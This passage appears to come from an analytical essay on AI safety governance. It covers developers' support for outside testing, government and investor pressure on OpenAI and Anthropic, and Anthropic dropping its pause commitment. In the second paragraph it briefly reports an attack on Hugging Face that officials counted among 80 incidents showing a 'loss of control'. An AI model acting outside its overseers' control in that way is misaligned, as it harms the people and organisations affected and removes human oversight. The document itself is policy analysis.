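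Anthropic now wants more than transparency. It supported both state laws, and Amodei has since called for mandatory outside testing, with a government agency able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, according to The Decoder. The Innsbruck experiment suggests why a developer that means to keep its promises might want such a rule, since it would also bind rivals. A large company could also like it because smaller competitors would find the tests harder to afford.

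OpenAI would have had reasons to invite evaluators in even if Anthropic had done nothing, because companies also answer to governments and investors, and this pressure was strong in autumn 2026. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. When OpenAI named its evaluators that same week, it said their work also supported its commitments under the White House accord. Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

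Investors can encourage or discourage safety measures. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it let METR inspect it, and buyers may pay more for a company that outsiders have inspected. But in July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't accept safety commitments that cut into returns. Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. This fits their argument at least as well as it fits the experiments, and their argument doesn't depend on developers distrusting each other.
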